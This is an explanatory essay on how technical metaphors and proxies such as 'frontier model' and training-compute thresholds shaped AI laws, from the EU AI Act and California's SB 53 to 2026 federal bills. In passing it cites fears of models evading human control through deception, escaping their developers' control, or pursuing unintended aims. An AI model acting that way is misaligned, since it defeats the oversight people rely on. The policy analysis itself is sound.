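# Simplified technical metaphors in AI legislation and their effects

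## How does a technical phrase get into a law, and what can it change there?

Legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the statutes, regulations and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use AI systems. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects including faked videos, biased decision software and loss of human control over AI. The European Union adopted one broad regulation, the AI Act, in 2024.

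Most legislators are not engineers and learned about AI largely through short phrases, such as "frontier model", "black box", "hallucination", "kill switch" and "watermark", and a single number for computing power. Any short phrase leaves things out, which does little harm in a speech, but in a law the omission can determine which companies have duties and what a regulator has to prove.

### The technology in plain words

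A modern AI model is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers in the calculation, called *weights* or parameters.

*Training* is how developers set those numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with other examples billions of times. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes. In AI law, the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as an addition or a multiplication, and it doesn't measure speed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) as typical for a model with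 a billion weights and a large body of training data (collected in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026). The best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, are a hundred and a thousand times higher.

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having the training data or repeating the training. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually much smaller in scale, that adapts a finished model to a narrower job or changes how it behaves. *Running* a model, which engineers call inference, means giving it an input and computing the output without changing the weights. A product like ChatGPT combines a model with other software, such as safety filters, so a rule about "models" and a rule about "systems" can cover different things.

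### Metaphors, proxies and legal terms

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, more familiar thing, which emphasizes some features and hides others. Calling data "the new oil" makes it look like a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and hides the question of whether the collector had any right to it. Comparing data to sunlight makes it look like a public resource that everyone should share, which draws attention away from the individual's claim to privacy.

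Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), discusses both comparisons in LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review that also lists 55 analogies for AI. He sorts them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. The list includes "brain", "alien" and "the new electricity", and Maas notes the issues each entry raises for policymakers, such as proliferation and the laws of war for "weapon", or confidentiality and whose interests the software serves for "advisor". Strictly speaking, an analogy differs from a metaphor because it also explains or predicts something, but Maas uses the words almost interchangeably because people seem to process both similarly. He thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not wrong. His notes on policy implications are his own reading of each phrase, and he did not measure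 whether any of them affected a vote.

Comparisons matter more to lawyers than to most people because legal categories determine which rules apply. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on power and AI governance, product liability applies if AI is treated as a tool, safety regulation if it is treated as infrastructure, and the rules for online platforms if it is treated as an intermediary.

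In the mid-2000s, US courts that heard censorship disputes over search results tended to compare the search engine to older things such as the newspaper editorial, according to LawAI's review. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. If a judge sees a results page as a kind of editorial, the ranking counts as protected opinion, and a website owner who complains that the engine buried the site will probably lose. A judge who compared the search engine to a telephone company, which has to carry everybody's calls, would have asked different questions.

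A proxy is something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about, as a minimum drinking age stands in for maturity. Unlike a metaphor, it involves no comparison, and it fails when the measure no longer tracks the target. The US export controls of the 1990s set performance thresholds for "high-performance computers" as though the technology would not improve. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later built a system that could put them in space without technically completing an orbit. Maas calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification".

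Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. They are proxies for what worries lawmakers, a model's capabilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, led the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules in 2024 for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ranjit Singh, writing in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, compares the role of computing power in that scheme to that of fissile material in nuclear controls, where the material marks out what deserves watching. People came to use the number much as they use a metaphor, so "a 10^26 model" starts to sound like "a dangerous model", a claim that a count of arithmetic steps cannot support.

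A defined legal term has the meaning a statute gives it wherever the definition applies, even if people ordinarily use the word differently. If a statute leaves a word undefined, courts in many countries use its ordinary meaning, so a judge may read "advanced AI" in a way AI researchers would not recognise.

### From the briefing room to the bill

Officials pick up a vocabulary before anyone drafts a bill. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, argues that they take much of it from marketing. Its example is the Bank of Singapore, which described one of its systems as pursuing "goals with intelligent initiative". When companies, academics and journalists all write that software "reasons" and "decides", a regulator who insists on a drier description makes the rules harder to read. The paper's argument is plausible, but the example shows only that such language was in use,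 not that officials borrowed it.

Hearings leave a better record. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that senators often left out witnesses' caveats when repeating their claims. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

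Metaphors at the hearings did not always pass from industry to government. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could get the AI genie back into its bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA used the same metaphor two hearings later. Leach picked passages that she judged representative, and another reader might have picked others. She studied only what people said at the hearings and did not trace whether any phrase entered a bill.

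Then somebody has to write the text, and hardly anybody starts from a blank page. Definitions of AI in existing or proposed law almost always descend from one of four ancestors, Cavello and colleagues found:

- the US defence authorization act of 2018;
- a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation;
- the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that defined "automated decision systems" by the decisions they affect;
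- the EU's definition of general-purpose AI.

Legislative staff told the handbook's editors that drafters reuse such text whole, trim it or combine two versions, often without knowing the original assumptions behind it.

The defence definition offers five alternative descriptions of AI, one of them a system "designed to think or act like a human". Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on it, explains that the Pentagon needed a broad definition so that one senior official could oversee all AI work and the department could justify its budgets. In a law that imposes duties on companies, a definition this broad also covers ordinary software. In 2020 Congress adopted a second definition, which is close to the OECD's and does not compare AI with human thought. Yet a 2022 statute on government use of AI and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office both refer to the 2018 defence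 definition. Nathan Walker, another contributor, calls those references mistakes, although the 2018 definition remains in force for its original purpose.

Smaller words spread between bills in the same way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, found that Colorado's AI Act, an Illinois bill and a vetoed Virginia bill all define a "deployer" as someone who "uses" a system.

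The phrase "foundation model" moved from a research paper into a statute. Researchers at Stanford coined it in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data, generally by "self-supervision" (training on data that nobody has labelled), and that others can adapt to many tasks. Biden's order kept the broad data and the self-supervision and added a minimum size and a list of security dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) dropped the training method and kept three conditions: a broad data set, a design for general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. The Stanford paper didn't need to specify how broad the data had to be, but a company's duties under the statute can depend on it. Miranda Bogen, who analysed SB 53 for the handbook, expects lawyers to fight over all three conditions.

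### Where in the text the phrase sits

Some parts of a statute bind people, and others explain the law. The binding parts, called operative provisions, create definitions, duties and penalties. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021), a guide from the US Congressional Research Service, explains each part of a federal bill and how much weight courts give it.

The long title at the head of a bill has almost no legal force. It comes before the enacting clause, the formula that makes the words after it law, so it never becomes law itself. The short title, the name people commonly use, does become law but rarely settles a dispute. Findings, in which Congress states the facts that prompted it to act, create no duties and cannot override clear text elsewhere. Judges consult all of these when an operative provision is ambiguous. The recitals in EU regulations, numbered paragraphs that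 give the reasons for the law, are a close equivalent. They are not substantive law either, but the EU's Court of Justice uses them to work out a regulation's purpose.

This guiding role can still decide a case. In 2002 the US Supreme Court had to determine how severe an impairment must be to count as a "disability" under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The act's findings included a figure for the number of disabled Americans. The Court reasoned that Congress would have cited a much higher figure if it had meant to include people with milder impairments, so it read the definition narrowly. For the six years until Congress rejected that reading in 2008, the statistic helped to keep people out of the law's protection. Findings also matter in constitutional challenges, because a court may check whether legislators documented the harm they used to justify a limit on speech.

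Definitions bind more directly. A definition imposes no duties itself, but it determines which models, companies or uses are covered by the duties elsewhere in the text. A hypothetical "Black Box Accountability Act" might apply its duties to every automated decision system. The phrase in the title would then change nothing, since the duties would fall on transparent and opaque systems alike. If the definition instead limited the duties to "black-box systems", every company would have a reason to argue that its own system is not one, and judges would have to decide how opaque a system must be to qualify. A duty also needs someone to enforce it. Killion warns that a ban without an enforcement mechanism may not stop the conduct it forbids.

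### After enactment

Agencies then fill in the detail with regulations, which are binding, and guidance, which mostly explains how the agency interprets the law. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" but gives no number. The Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold can still fall outside the definition if it only transcribes speech. The Commission can revise guidelines far more easily than the EU can amend the Act, so an outdated proxy does less damage in guidelines. This flexibility leaves companies with some uncertainty.

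For forty years, US federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Congress may still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so the introduction to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But if Congress enacts a vague metaphor and says nothing more, a judge will now have the last word on what it means.

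Copying also occurs in state guidance for schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares passages from West Virginia's and Utah's guidance with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative, and shows text copied between them. The study also counts the runs of five, eight and ten words shared by pairs of guidance documents. These counts show which documents resemble each other, but not who copied from whom.

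The last step is enforcement. In California and Colorado, the state attorney general has to show that a company falls under the law's wording and broke a duty tied to that wording.

### Four questions for every phrase

Four questions help show how a technical phrase affected a law: what did it simplify, where does it appear in the legal text, how did it change the law's scope, and how did it change enforcement? A phrase can change scope through over-inclusion (covering things lawmakers did not mean to cover) or under-inclusion (missing things they meant to cover).

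The verb "infers" entered Colorado's AI Act of 2024 through the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD's 2019 definition described a system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The revised version describes one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Colorado copied this wording almost unchanged. The word has legal force in the Act because it is part of the definition, but it blurs two meanings. Engineers use "inference" to mean running a model, while most other people use it to mean a kind of reasoning.

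Experts already disagree about how the verb "infer" affects the definition's scope. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who reviewed the OECD text for the handbook, argues that the definition misses ELIZA, an early rule-based chatbot, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because neither infers in either sense. She also objects that it covers ordinary physics-based weather forecasting. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a physics simulation infers no more than a chess program does. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado, reads the same verb as covering rule-based systems. An attorney general who pursued a company over a rule-based hiring tool could spend the first months of the case arguing about that word before reaching the question of discrimination.

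Colorado's drafters limited the damage by applying the main duties only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for consequential decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like, so much less depends on the word "infers". Nicholas Garcia, one of the handbook's editors, notices the same habit in many AI laws, where companion terms such as "consequential decision" often determine whom the law covers. He suggests that drafters can leave AI undefined where those terms are enough by themselves.

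## How did "frontier model" become a legal category?

Most of the duties in Colorado's AI Act depend on what people use a system for. Lawmakers who feared that AI would help someone build a weapon, or that a model would escape its developer's control, wanted duties to begin before a model had any users, and perhaps before its training had finished. They needed a term for the model itself, and in the United States that term became "frontier model".

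The frontier is the leading edge of a field, so in ordinary use a frontier model is one of the best of its time and stops being one when better models arrive. In 2023, policy researchers gave the phrase a second meaning, a model that could do severe harm. US statutes now rely on neither meaning. California's SB 53 classifies any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable or dangerous it is, and the model remains one after better models arrive.

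### A definition by danger

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three companies that rules on frontier AI would probably cover.

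The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as highly capable models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. In its view, no model of the time had reached that level, and nobody could reliably predict when one would, so it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models from frontier AI, such as a drug-discovery program that found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for highly toxic molecules. They reasoned that anyone who builds a tool to find poisons intends or at least foresees the harm, so a more targeted law suits the case better. Where existing laws did not cover such tools, they considered it urgent to change those laws.

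They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Part of the difficulty was that some of the duties they proposed, such as a risk assessment before training, would apply before the model existed. A definition based on danger would require judging how dangerous a planned model would be, and in 2023 nobody had a rigorous way to do that. In an appendix, they looked for a test that developers could apply to a plan. Training compute fits because developers budget for it before they start. They offered 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, and again as a possible line below which developers would be exempt. They didn't base either suggestion on a finding that danger begins at 10^26, and they wrote that none of their options seemed "fully satisfying".

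Some contributors preferred a definition closer to the ordinary meaning, in which frontier development is work that pushes past existing capabilities. A regulator might measure this by asking whether a model used more training compute than those already in use, so the threshold would rise automatically with each larger model. The appendix describes frontier AI as "a dynamic category", which fits either approach, since defences against AI improve and algorithms become more efficient.

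Politicians and companies took up the vocabulary at about the same time. In 2023, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. That same year, governments met in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in connection with a second summit in Seoul. Companies were describing their own products as frontier AI more than a year before California put the term in a statute.

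### The executive order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead called roughly the same group of models "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. The broader of the order's two definitions covered models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A developer could not take its model out of the category by adding safety filters.

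For the duty to report to the government, however, the order set an interim test that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which brought in specialised models that the general threshold would have missed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from LawAI, contrasts the subjective judgements in the broad definition with this simple list of criteria, which a laboratory could check against its own records.

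In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Its title included the word "frontier", but its duties applied to "covered models", a term whose definition changed a great deal in four months.

The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Wiener's side wanted the bill to remain effective as better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing.

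Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the final version replaced the comparison of abilities with a cost test. A model was covered only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which only the legislature could have changed.

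The change from "or" to "and" mattered more than either number, because it meant the law would cover less as computing became cheaper. The May version would have covered a model trained in 2028 with 3 × 10^25 operations if it matched the best of 2024, but the final version would not. The May version would also have covered a model trained that year with 2 × 10^26 operations, which the final version would have exempted if lower prices had brought its cost down to $60 million. In 2024 a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so nobody would have noticed the difference at first.

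Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". The bill would also have put duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters and, controversially, required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### Four layers in the state laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which imposes far lighter duties. The statute defines "frontier model," and a company has to work through four definitions to learn which duties apply to it.

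The definitions start with the foundation model, which must meet the three conditions on data, design and adaptability that Miranda Bogen expects lawyers to dispute. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

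SB 53's lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model, apply to every frontier developer. Only the large ones must write, publish and follow a safety framework. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold, but that is true only of the heaviest duties.

The top layer depends on the company's revenue, not on the model. If two companies trained identical models, and one had revenue of $600 million and the other $100 million, only the first would have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a poor measure of who can afford a large training run, because investors pay for much of that and their money does not count as revenue.

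An earlier version of Wiener's bill partly addressed dangerous models from smaller developers. If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the leaders, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report to the legislature with a proposal. The bill would not have covered those developers until the legislature passed another law. The final version dropped this clause.

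New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. An earlier version combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, much as SB 1047 had. It also covered models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model had appeared that January. It also sees a weakness in naming a technique, since the clause would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. The final text has no distillation clause and follows California's compute and revenue thresholds. CSIS infers that legislators noticed the weakness, but dropping the clause did not address the small models that had caused the worry.

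AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted SB 315. California, New York and Illinois now all have laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside evaluation of models, which drafters in California and New York had proposed and then removed. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would define its scope by spending alone, covering developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models within 12 months. That would include a cheap model from a company with a large research programme, which the 10^26 threshold can miss.

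### A frontier that moves

None of the definitions in SB 53 refers to any other model. A law that compared models would have to specify which ones to compare, and when. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared models against a fixed 2024 standard, so it would eventually have covered every model that matched the best of that year.

The EU's AI Act kept the comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard changes as they improve. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. To make the rule workable, the drafters added a presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that number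 based on its performance, the size and quality of its training data, its number of users and other criteria. The US definitions, by contrast, exclude any model under 10^26 operations, whatever it can do.

Defining the category by comparison with the most advanced models also has a drawback. A model that ranked among the most advanced in 2025 may lag far behind them by 2028 but be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Taken literally, Article 3(64) would let it drop out of the category merely because other models had improved. The danger it poses depends partly on whether defences have also improved, which Anderljung and colleagues had given as one reason the category would change. A fixed threshold at least keeps the older model covered by the law.

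The European Commission needs staff who can judge a model's abilities, and a company just below the compute threshold cannot be sure whether the rules apply to it. Californian companies can work this out more easily. *Legal Considerations* recommends that American drafters at least consider having the legislature enact a broad definition and an agency write and update the technical one. Biden's executive order had that structure, but California's SB 53 puts the threshold in the statute.

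### The federal texts of 2026

Members of Congress had been drafting their own definitions since 2024. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, applied to "covered frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations and either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing for systems above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

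The Trump administration, which opposed state regulation of AI, became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In June the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which companies may give the government access to their models before release. Officials also acted on particular models. On 12 June an export-control directive blocked foreign citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

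Officials who act on one model at a time don't need to define "frontier model", but without a definition companies have no threshold to check their models against. Five Democratic senators complained in August about what the office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, asked what standards the administration used to assess a frontier model.

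In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a discussion draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines a foundation model by the same three conditions as SB 53 and a frontier model by the same 10^26 threshold. The draft also copied the broad 2018 defence definition of AI. This did little harm here, because the definition of a frontier model depends on a separate term, "artificial intelligence model", which the drafters defined as a set of weights.

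On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this time using the 2020 statutory definition of AI. They applied that definition to "artificial intelligence model" as well, which removed the clear statement that a model is a set of weights. The print on Trahan's website gives the threshold as "10✖26", with a multiplication sign, which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the intended figure, 10^26.

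The drafters changed the tests for companies more than the test for models:

| Text | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, interim test (2023, since revoked) | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Any company developing one |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some fine-tuned versions | Any developer |
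| SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Anyone training one; "large" above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Only those above $50 million in yearly revenue; "large" above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Anyone training one; "large" above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion spent on AI development; "very large" above $5 billion with at least $10 billion spent |

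The FRONTIER Act's amounts cover three years and include affiliates. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside organisation as well, to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

Counting spending partly fixes the problem with using revenue to identify large developers. A laboratory that earned $100 million a year and spent $3 billion on development over three years would fall below California's threshold for large developers but count as large under the FRONTIER Act. A laboratory with the same spending and almost no sales would still not face the heavier duties, because the bill requires minimum levels of both revenue and spending.

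The FRONTIER Act would have directed a Commerce Department official to set each threshold where it best separates dangerous models from the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill would have let the official only "increase" it. If the threshold turned out to be too high, Congress would have had to pass another law to lower it. Anderljung and colleagues had considered a threshold that would fall by formula as algorithms improved, just as some sums in American law rise with inflation.

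The bill as introduced would also have stopped states from imposing new duties of their own on the same subjects, and Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. By December Trahan had a revised version, without Obernolte formally on board, and two rival proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what happens to a developer once its model is in scope:

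- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on licensed outside evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act covers advanced models and would require approval before a developer could release one.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers meet standards set by the government, including possible limits on how fast capabilities grow.

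*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, promises "real guardrails on frontier models" but does not explain the term. Under SB 53, a company covered by the definition has to publish some documents. Under the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts, it might be unable to sell its product, so it would have far more reason to design a training run to avoid the definition, or to go to court over what it means.

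### Objections to the word

Some names for these models contain a warning. "Dual-use" groups a model with equipment an army might buy, and "systemic risk" names the hazard. "Frontier" suggests exploration and leadership, and a company loses nothing by accepting it. Anthropic called its own proposal for legislators the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. The word also seems to have lasted better than "safety" in US and international policy. CSIS notes that the third AI summit, in 2025, became the AI Action Summit, and that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meanwhile, Republicans and Democrats kept using "frontier" in bills.

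According to CSIS, the texts resemble each other because the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in drafting them, and because most state bills took their compute threshold from Biden's order. Companies had a good deal of influence over the result. The strictest proposals failed, and those that resembled existing industry practice became law. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may come to favour them. But companies could have had this influence whatever the models were called, so it is not evidence that the word "frontier" survived because it flatters the industry.

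The argument that compute thresholds miss dangerous narrow tools is stronger. Newsom wrote in his veto that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His point applies just as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Biden's order had included a separate, much lower threshold for biology models, but SB 1047, SB 53, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced all lack one. The 2024 Senate bill did mention models designed for biology or chemistry, but only those above 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered a specialised model trained with a hundredth of that compute. The researchers who excluded narrow models in 2023 had assumed that other laws would deal with them, but drafters copied the exclusion more readily than this condition.

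Another complaint is that focusing on the largest models draws attention away from AI systems already in use. The FRONTIER Act counts a harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Software that wrongly rejects thousands of rental applicants would not meet that test. The Great American AI Act would have left most companies that merely use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

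Defenders reply that this is the purpose of the category. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of regulating models argue that it puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they see fit. Supporters of regulating uses answer that their approach leaves developers free to experiment. Carnegie finds serious objections to both approaches and notes that rules on uses can be just as onerous. The two kinds of law can also coexist. The FRONTIER Act as introduced limited the states in other ways but expressly preserved their power to regulate those who deploy and use AI, so a state could still have pursued the tenant-screening company. The complaint is stronger as a point about legislators' time, but nobody has measured whether the time spent on frontier bills would otherwise have gone to laws on housing or hiring.

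The best argument for a narrow category is that it spares small firms. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions so that small and academic developers, who add little to the overall risk, would not have to wonder whether a rule applied to them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for aiming at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A computing threshold alone gives small firms certainty only for a time, because computing becomes cheaper and more of them can reach the threshold. The tiers based on revenue and spending protect them for longer.

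In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although its compute threshold was ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The technology investor David Sacks asked in response, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He may be right that it would reach start-ups. But his question uses the ordinary meaning of "frontier" to attack a legal threshold, and a model well behind the leaders can still help someone build a weapon.

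## Why did lawmakers use computing power to decide which models count?

Sacks's question treats a compute threshold as a marker of the most advanced models. The researchers who recommended such thresholds had a more modest purpose, which was to give regulators an easy way to decide which models to examine. That later examination would determine what a developer had to do. Some lawmakers adopted both steps, and others adopted only the threshold.

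### The advisers' case

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Experiments have found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute leads to lower *loss*, a measure of how far a model's outputs are from the right answers. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, which can make a model more dangerous because people may misuse it, it may pursue aims its developer did not intend, or more people will rely on it and suffer when it fails. Because each step of this argument is weaker than the one before, Heim and Koessler described compute as a "crude" proxy for capabilities and an "even cruder" one for the risk of large-scale harm.

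Lawmakers accepted that other measures track danger better, such as tests of what a model can do, estimates of the risk itself, or (for harms that grow with use) the number of users. But nobody can test a model before training it or count its users before releasing it, whereas developers budget for compute in advance, as Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how long they ran without seeing the developer's code or data.

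A compute threshold has two further advantages. Developers who cut compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model, so evasion is partly self-defeating. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a specific exemption.

Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve as an "initial filter". A company that crossed it would have to tell the government about its model and pay to test what the model could do. The test results, not the compute figure, would determine which precautions the company had to keep. A regulator could order precautions at the threshold as long as it could lift them if they proved unnecessary. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, had argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any threshold would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her objections were relevant but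 overlooked how limited the threshold's role needed to be. Their reply works only for laws that go on to test the models and use the results to decide which precautions stay.

Lawmakers chose computing power largely because it was convenient. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which recommends ways to close gaps in these laws, the main reason for using compute is that it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

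Other people's descriptions of the rules dropped some of the caveats. On 18 July 2025, the day the European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission defines models with systemic risk as those with "very advanced computing capabilities". The AI Act's phrase is "high-impact capabilities", which refers to what a model can do. Adding "computing" would make a reader think the hazard lay in the machinery. The error appeared in a single news story and had no legal effect.

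The European Commission has also shortened its own test for general-purpose models. Its guidelines call the 10^23 rule of thumb an "indicative criterion" and allow exceptions, but its website tells companies that a model that meets the criterion "is considered to be" general-purpose. A firm with a large speech-transcription model could conclude from the website that the rules cover its model, although the guidelines exempt it.

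### How to count the steps

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains the two ways developers can estimate training compute.

The first works from the design of the model. For many large language models, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into producing an output, and about four go into working out how to correct the weights.

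By this formula, training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26, so the model could have "systemic risk" under EU law without being a "frontier model" under California law.

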